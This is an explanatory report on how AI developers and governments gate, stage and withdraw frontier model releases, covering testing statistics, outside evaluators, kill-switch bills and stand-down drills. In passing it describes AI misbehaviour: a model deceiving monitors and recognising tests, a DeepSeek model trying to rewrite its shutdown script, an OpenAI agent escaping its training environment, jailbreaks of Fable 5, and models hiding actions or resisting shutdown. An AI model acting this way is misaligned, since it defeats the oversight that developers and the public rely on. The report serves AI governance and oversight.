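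The code therefore requires companies to have all four parts of a gate but lets them set the thresholds. The AI Office receives the report, but companies don't need its approval to release a model. The Commission can later order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is effective for a hosted model but much less useful once people have copied the weights.

An executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer certain frontier models to the US government for testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Nair reports that the Department of Commerce approved a broad launch after more testing.

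That approval makes the framework look less voluntary in practice than it is officially. Around the same time, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks because of national security risks. The power to issue such orders gives the government considerable influence over a company deciding whether to volunteer.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would run a similar review of up to 30 days. According to Business Standard, it would test for cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that bypass their safeguards, and would update its tests every quarter. The review would cover open and closed models from any country. It would start as voluntary and might become mandatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body early in 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

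| Gate | Property | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's November process | Acceptable behaviour and low risk of severe harm | Company tests, internal use, some outside tests | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | A training run that is safe to continue | A structured argument | Still under development | Three OpenAI managers |
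| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Catastrophic risk under control | Risk Reports | Anthropic's judgement, partly dependent on its lead | Anthropic |
| EU code | Acceptable systemic risk | Company tests, usually with outside evaluators | Levels the company defines | The company, though the Commission can step in later |
| US government access | No serious threat to national security | Government tests | No published pass mark | Formally the company |
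| Hassabis's standards body | Low cyber, biological and agent risks | The body's own tests | Not yet set | The company at first |

The thresholds are the least developed part of every gate in the table. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have suggested a common measure to help set them. Whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. The levels would be based on perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

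Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's model could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability without its perplexity changing much. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with its own internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

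### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of one serious failure per million tasks, then runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

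To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A system that failed once in a million tasks would still fail 1,200 times a week if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gave it one task a week.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate the tests cannot rule out | Weekly failures at that rate in 1.2 billion tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
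| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number may be much smaller. Whether 1,200 failures a week is acceptable depends on what the failures are. Most people would tolerate 1,200 rude replies, but not 1,200 cases of an agent deleting a hospital's records.

A computer can run 3 million short conversations quite cheaply, but 3 million hour-long tests would take 125 days if the developer ran 1,000 at once, which is longer than some models stay at the frontier.

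Developers need fewer tests if they know where failures are likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a mental health crisis, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice only in those conversations. After 3,000 clean tests with simulated crises, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 within that group, or one in a million across all conversations. Targeting the tests this way cuts the number needed by a factor of a thousand, but it helps only with dangers the developer has thought of.

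Using several layers of protection can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a model misbehaves in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses at most 1 in 100 cases of misbehaviour, then misbehaviour goes undetected in at most about one in a million tasks. The developer could support these figures with roughly 30,000 clean tests of the model and 300 staged failures that the monitor catches every time. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a model that hid its intentions could pass the behavioural tests and deceive the monitor for the same reason. This is why OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

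The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. Both assumptions are doubtful. Some models appear to recognise when they are being tested, and developers increasingly use other AI models as graders. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, warned that such graders can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers or models from their own company. If a grader detects only half of the failures, the developer needs 6 million clean results instead of 3 million.

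Anthropic's paper also criticises testing a model by asking it one question and recording whether it refuses. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly, yet people who needed a kind reply and directions to help would get neither. Other models refuse a harmful request at first but agree after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one inappropriate reply.

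### Readiness levels for machine learning

A developer that runs every test just before launch will be under pressure to ignore bad results, because it has already spent the money and promised the product. Engineers in other fields spread their checks over the whole project. NASA, for example, rates spacecraft technology on a scale of readiness levels that runs from a basic principle to a system that has worked in space. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted the scale in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*.

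Their scale runs from 0 to 9. A project begins with an idea and basic research, moves through proofs of concept, and then passes from researchers to a product team, which builds it into an application and connects it to other software. At level 8 the team tests the finished system in the conditions it expects to meet, for instance by running the new system alongside the old one without acting on the new one's output. Reviewers then decide whether to launch. Level 9 is deployment, during which the team watches for changes in the data and in the system's performance.

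Reviewers assess the project between levels. The reviewers change as the project advances, from fellow researchers to a group that represents everyone with a stake in the product. A document called a card accompanies the system and records its requirements, test results and known weaknesses. If a review finds a fundamental problem, the project goes back to an earlier level.

This would have helped with the GPT-4o update. The new reward signal would have started again at a lower level, and the card could have recorded the testers' unease as an open question that someone had to answer.

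The scale works best when a team can state what its system is for. A program that finds growths in colonoscopy videos has a definite job, known users and an agreed measure of success. A general chatbot has none of these, so its expected operating conditions include almost anything a person might type. The scale also rates only the technology, so a system that works as its makers intended can rate highly even if society can't yet cope with it.

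### Whether society is ready

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that building a system with any given capability gets cheaper over time, so more and more developers can do it. Controls on a few leading companies will eventually stop working. They recommend that society also prepare for the capability to spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Against AI-written phishing, for example, police could prosecute the senders, companies could require a second proof of identity at login, and banks could refund the victims.

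A capability usually appears in a leading model some time before it reaches models that almost anyone can get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments and companies should use it to build defences.

Her idea suggests a test of readiness, which is whether society can build adequate defences before the buffer ends. Suppose hospitals need eight months to repair the software flaws that a new model can exploit. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates the open-weight gap at three to twelve months. Hospitals will be ready if the gap is twelve months, but exposed for five months if it is three. A developer can give hospitals and security experts longer to prepare by giving them access first or warning them before it announces the model.

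Other criteria could measure institutions' capacity to cope with a release. A planning office would be ready for a tool that makes objections easier to write if it had plenty of spare capacity or an agreed way to sort the objections. A school could check whether its teachers have a way to assess students who use chatbots. The institutions can answer these questions better than an AI company can.

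The main objection to making release depend on readiness is that people may not prepare until the system arrives. If every school and planning office had to be ready first, the slowest would delay release for everyone, and an institution that disliked the technology could block it by doing nothing. Toner's approach partly avoids this problem because the buffer ends whether or not people use it. The buffer is therefore more useful as a deadline for defenders than as a condition that every institution must meet. A developer could still make release conditional on a few essential defences, such as repairs to widely used software.

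Companies' existing release checks barely address this kind of readiness. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A decline in entry-level jobs over three years is not instantaneous, people disagree about how to measure its cause, and a government might be able to remedy it. The framework also leaves persuasion to other company policies, such as limits on using OpenAI's tools in political campaigns.

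OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the company's approach to the EU code and a Californian law, is somewhat broader. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, and its assessments can draw on market analysis and monitoring after release. OpenAI must update the framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This partly addresses the problem of systems that become dangerous long after release. But the Californian law concerns catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so harm spread thinly over millions of people would not qualify.

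The EU code comes closest to covering broad social effects. Companies that sign it must consider risks to society as a whole, such as those to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Its detailed requirements still concentrate on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. No OpenAI or Anthropic gate makes release depend on the likely effect on employment, education or the workload of public offices.

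Companies have some excuse for this. If 20 developers' models together reduce hiring, each developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference, so release checks on individual models are a poor way to control their combined effect. Governments are better placed to monitor the labour market and help people who lose work. The excuse is much weaker for effects that a company can measure in its own product, such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

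### Outside evaluators

Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies that profit when their systems pass. A company can choose easy tests, interpret a doubtful result generously or change the threshold for passing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in late 2026, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

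Outside evaluators find things that developers miss or don't publish. CAISI measured how readily DeepSeek's models obeyed jailbreaks, and Concordia AI found one trying to rewrite its own shutdown script. These evaluators could study a finished model but had less opportunity to see how the company trained it, which tests the company discarded or what its employees worried about.

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work partly inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

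Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six of its staff will spend four months checking four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

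These terms allow much more scrutiny than a test of a finished model, but less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. An Apollo assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

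According to three employees, staff had discussed GPT-4o's flattery in an internal channel. An assessor with access to those messages might have raised the problem before the launch.

Access alone wouldn't have stopped that launch, because the assessors can publish their findings but OpenAI decides what to release. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants independent testers to have legal power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz supports independent audits in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that a company could satisfy the wording of a required risk report while defeating its purpose. A legal gate would need thresholds clear enough for an outsider to tell when a model had failed, and none of the existing gates has published a full set of them.

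## Staged release and withdrawal

Release gates will sometimes let a bad system through, because tests miss some failures. A developer can limit the damage by using staged release, giving access to successively larger groups with a check before each expansion, and by preparing to withdraw the system. Both methods require control over access, so they suit hosted models but mostly fail for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

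### Six steps

An early plan for withdrawing a hosted model came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They adapted methods that cybersecurity teams use after a break-in. Combined with later advice on agents, their plan comes to six steps:

1. Limit who can use the system and what it can do.
2. Watch for specific harms, listed in advance.
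3. Decide beforehand what evidence will trigger a response, and who can act on it.
4. Cut access when that evidence appears.
5. Remove the system's passwords and keys, and move the work that depends on it elsewhere.
6. Fix the fault and repair what harm remains.

Any loosening of a usage limit is worth treating as a new stage of release, because it can have unexpectedly large effects even when the model doesn't change. In one of the report's fictional cases, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send its model each hour. The old limit had forced automated agents to stop a few minutes into every hour. Under the higher limit, agents become practical, startups sell them widely, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

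The trigger has to be specific enough to recognise. For biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest evidence that a user has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or to design a harmless organism by similar methods. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous model.

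Someone with the authority to act also has to be available. In another fictional case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning. An automatic rule suspends most access once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that something has interfered with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader is authorized to shut the model down and does so. Real delays can also last hours. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop the agent that escaped its training environment in September 2026.

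Letting more people stop a system makes stopping faster but causes more false alarms. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real alarms.

### Restricting a system without shutting it down

False alarms do less harm if the first response is mild. Besides a full shutdown, O'Brien and colleagues list four milder corrections: blocking some users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling some of its functions, and forbidding some uses.

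Suppose a suspected fault, if real, would cause $500 million of damage a day. Shutting the model down would prevent all the damage but cost customers $50 million a day. If shutdown is the only option, it is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 10%. Suppose the company could instead disable one function, which would prevent half the damage and cost customers $2 million a day. That is worthwhile above a 0.8% chance and remains the better choice until the chance reaches about 19%. With this second option, the company can therefore act on much weaker evidence, but it needs stronger evidence to justify a full shutdown.

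These ideas have since appeared in a bill before the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and lists similar measures, from slowing a model down to switching it off. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also recommends the corrections, but it calls the 2023 report "our report", so it doesn't show that outsiders had adopted them. AI companies now use several of the same methods, though they could have learned them from cybersecurity, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

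### Removing an agent and repairing the harm

Withdrawing an agent takes more work than closing a chat window because the agent may hold keys to a company's databases, and other software may depend on its output. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix, who recommends first reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity. That review can reveal people and programs that nobody knew depended on it. He would also archive the agent's instructions and keep a way to restore it, in case removing it causes worse problems than the agent did.

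The company then has to cancel the agent's credentials, the keys and digital passes that let it into other systems. If they stay active, an attacker could use them after the agent has been withdrawn. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI company, advises giving each agent its own key, so that staff can cancel one without disrupting the others. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends making credentials expire automatically. An agent that its owner has forgotten would then still lose access.

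Repair is the last step and is often incomplete. If a user has already shared a pathogen design, closing the account won't retrieve it, although fixing the model can stop the next user from getting one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning safety-critical customers first, considering refunds, and finding out why earlier checks missed the fault. They also want service contracts to allow emergency withdrawals, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model just to meet an availability promise.

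Their recovery plan mostly concerns the model, its customers and other developers. It would do little for a student who left college on a chatbot's advice, or for a hospital whose doctors had lost some of their skill.

### What staging buys

Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A trial with 10,000 people would have about a 10% chance of producing a case in its first week, while a release to 12 million users would produce about 120 cases.

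| Users | Average cases per week | Chance of at least one case in a week | Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 30 weeks |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 3 weeks |
| 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 2 days |
| 12 million | 120 | Nearly 100% | 4 hours |

A small first stage can reveal common faults but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. A stage of a million people would reveal rare faults within days, while exposing far fewer people than a full release.

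One case is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, however, because it looks like an accident or a private misfortune. Suppose the developer recognises a pattern after ten reports, and only one victim in ten reports the harm. About 100 people will then suffer harm before the developer recognises the pattern, however many users the system has. If the developer releases the system to 12 million people, it reaches 100 cases in six days, and another 360 people suffer harm during the three weeks it takes to find and apply a remedy, for a total of 460. If it releases the system to one million people first, reaching 100 cases takes ten weeks, but only 30 more people suffer harm during the three weeks of repair, for a total of 130.

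In this example, staging saves 330 people from harm, entirely by reducing the harm done while the developer works on a remedy. However, 11 million people must wait at least ten weeks for a system that may be very useful to them.

Better monitoring improves both results. If the developer asks users directly about the harm and half of the victims report it, about 20 cases are enough to produce ten reports. The million-person stage then takes two weeks and harms about 50 people. So a developer that stages a release without looking for particular harms gets much less from the delay than it could.

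### What staging misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 users and enlarges the group every four weeks, to 100,000, then a million, and finally 12 million in week 12. If the harm takes six months of use to appear, the first users will show it around week 26, when 12 million people have already had the system for 14 weeks. The developer can still learn from following the first group, since they will show the harm before everyone else, but it will have to withdraw the system from 12 million people instead of holding it back.

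Other harms appear only when most people use the system. In Critch and Russell's story about the advice bot, the danger came from friends all getting the same advice. If a trial gives the bot to a random 10% of young people, the chance that five particular friends all have it is one in 100,000. If half of young people use it, the chance is about 3%, so many such groups will exist.

A developer could detect this harm by releasing the bot one place at a time, for example to everyone at one university. That would expose whole groups of friends at once, and the developer could compare the university with similar ones. Staging by place would work less well for effects on employment, because companies in one town compete with companies elsewhere, and workers can move.

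O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves it unclear how to assess a released model for slow or society-wide harms, and whether restricting the model would be an effective response. If companies have already reorganised their hiring around AI, withdrawing one model may only lead them to switch to another.

### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, developers limited access to three leading hosted models because of worries about cyberattacks.

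| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What most people lost or waited for | The whole model, three days after release | The whole model, before its wide launch | Advanced cyber functions |
| How long | 19 days | 13 days | Until OpenAI widens access |
| What prompted the limit | A US government order | A US government request | OpenAI's own assessment |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality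 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same ones. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

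This is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly and bring it back. It also shows that withdrawal can be blunt, since an order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too. But Fable had been out for only three days, so customers had had little time to build anything on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about the earlier withdrawals of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. None of these cases shows how hard it would be to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for two years.

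Nobody had agreed in advance on what would trigger a suspension. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. After the suspension, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If developers and officials had already shared such a scale, they could at least have discussed their disagreement in terms of a score.

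OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the opposite order, first to vetted partners and then to the public. The limited release began on 26 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Nair reports that OpenAI gave the authorities details of these partners and scheduled the public launch for Thursday, 9 July.

The two delays were similar in length, but the GPT-5.6 delay was much less disruptive because most people had never used the model. It gave the government time for more security tests, but thirteen days with vetted partners could reveal very little about how the public would use the model or about any harm that builds up over months. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the long-term default.

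A developer can stage the release of a system's capabilities separately, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity, and the company limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version OpenAI released more widely in September refuses advanced cyber requests. Most users could therefore use the model's other capabilities without waiting for OpenAI to resolve its concerns about hacking.

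Staged release works only while the restrictions hold. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. A filter keeps most users from reaching a dangerous ability, but the ability is still in the weights, so the protection depends on how well the filter works and how carefully the company chooses who can use the model without it.

### Copies on other companies' computers

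Developers don't run every copy of their hosted models. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee how they would respond if the security services or the AI Security Institute warned them about a dangerous model. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative said the company could stop a model it controlled, but did not always control models that other companies made available.

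The Fable suspension suggests that this problem is manageable when the hosts are large and cooperative. Anthropic later had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the suspension had also reached their cloud services. A host in a country that rejected the order might be less cooperative. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of everyone who hosts a model or has its weights, and use contracts to secure the right to restrict the model.

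Even a developer with full control may hesitate to cut off access to a model, because doing so can interrupt essential services. If a hospital or power company relies on the model, people could die in a sudden shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such customers arrange a fallback beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or trained staff. Hospital staff who have not done the job by hand for years, however, may no longer be able to do it well enough. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that it may be safer never to rely on AI for some uses, such as launching nuclear weapons.

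### Laws that could force a shutdown

The European Commission can already order a withdrawal under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no equivalent law, and the government used export controls against Fable. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to House records. A draft from ten days earlier would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would apply to companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million.

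The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to obey the order while it appealed, or pay up to $20 million a day.

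The draft bill sensibly addresses some of the problems above. The government would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier model. The bill could also cover a cloud company that earns enough from hosting someone else's model. But it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights, or many slow harms. The mental health crises that reporters linked to ChatGPT included three known deaths, well below the threshold of ten. The Amazon researchers' discovery would probably not have qualified either, because it caused no known damage and the model did not escape anyone's control.

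The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by a fast procedure that any one senator can stop, and Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that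 analyses prescriptions. His concern about broad wording is reasonable, but a narrower definition would address it. The Senate could still consider the bill under its ordinary procedure.

A third proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could then act before anyone was hurt, but officials would have to judge a danger that had not yet caused any damage.

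*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for mandatory kill switches. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the firm considers the timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president can veto it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back.

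### The stand-down drill

A company can have a legal duty to stop its AI agents, and a button for doing so, without knowing whether the button works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore proposes that organisations run a stand-down drill before giving agents access to real systems, especially in national security or critical infrastructure. In the drill, the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any systems.

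The drill is meant to check what the agents can still do, because an agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence. An agent consists of a model and a program called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If the harness still lets the model use those tools, the agent can keep working. A drill can reveal a forgotten key or a scheduled task that nobody had listed.

The drill should also cover teams of agents, because one agent may restart work that another has dropped. OpenAI's agents worked as a team when they attacked Hugging Face.

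The stand-down drill is still a proposal, and a successful drill would show only that the agents stopped on that occasion. An organisation would have to repeat the drill whenever it changed the model, the tools or the number of agents. It could also time how long the agents take to stop. If stopping takes two hours and the agents could do serious damage in ten minutes, they are not ready for the access they have.
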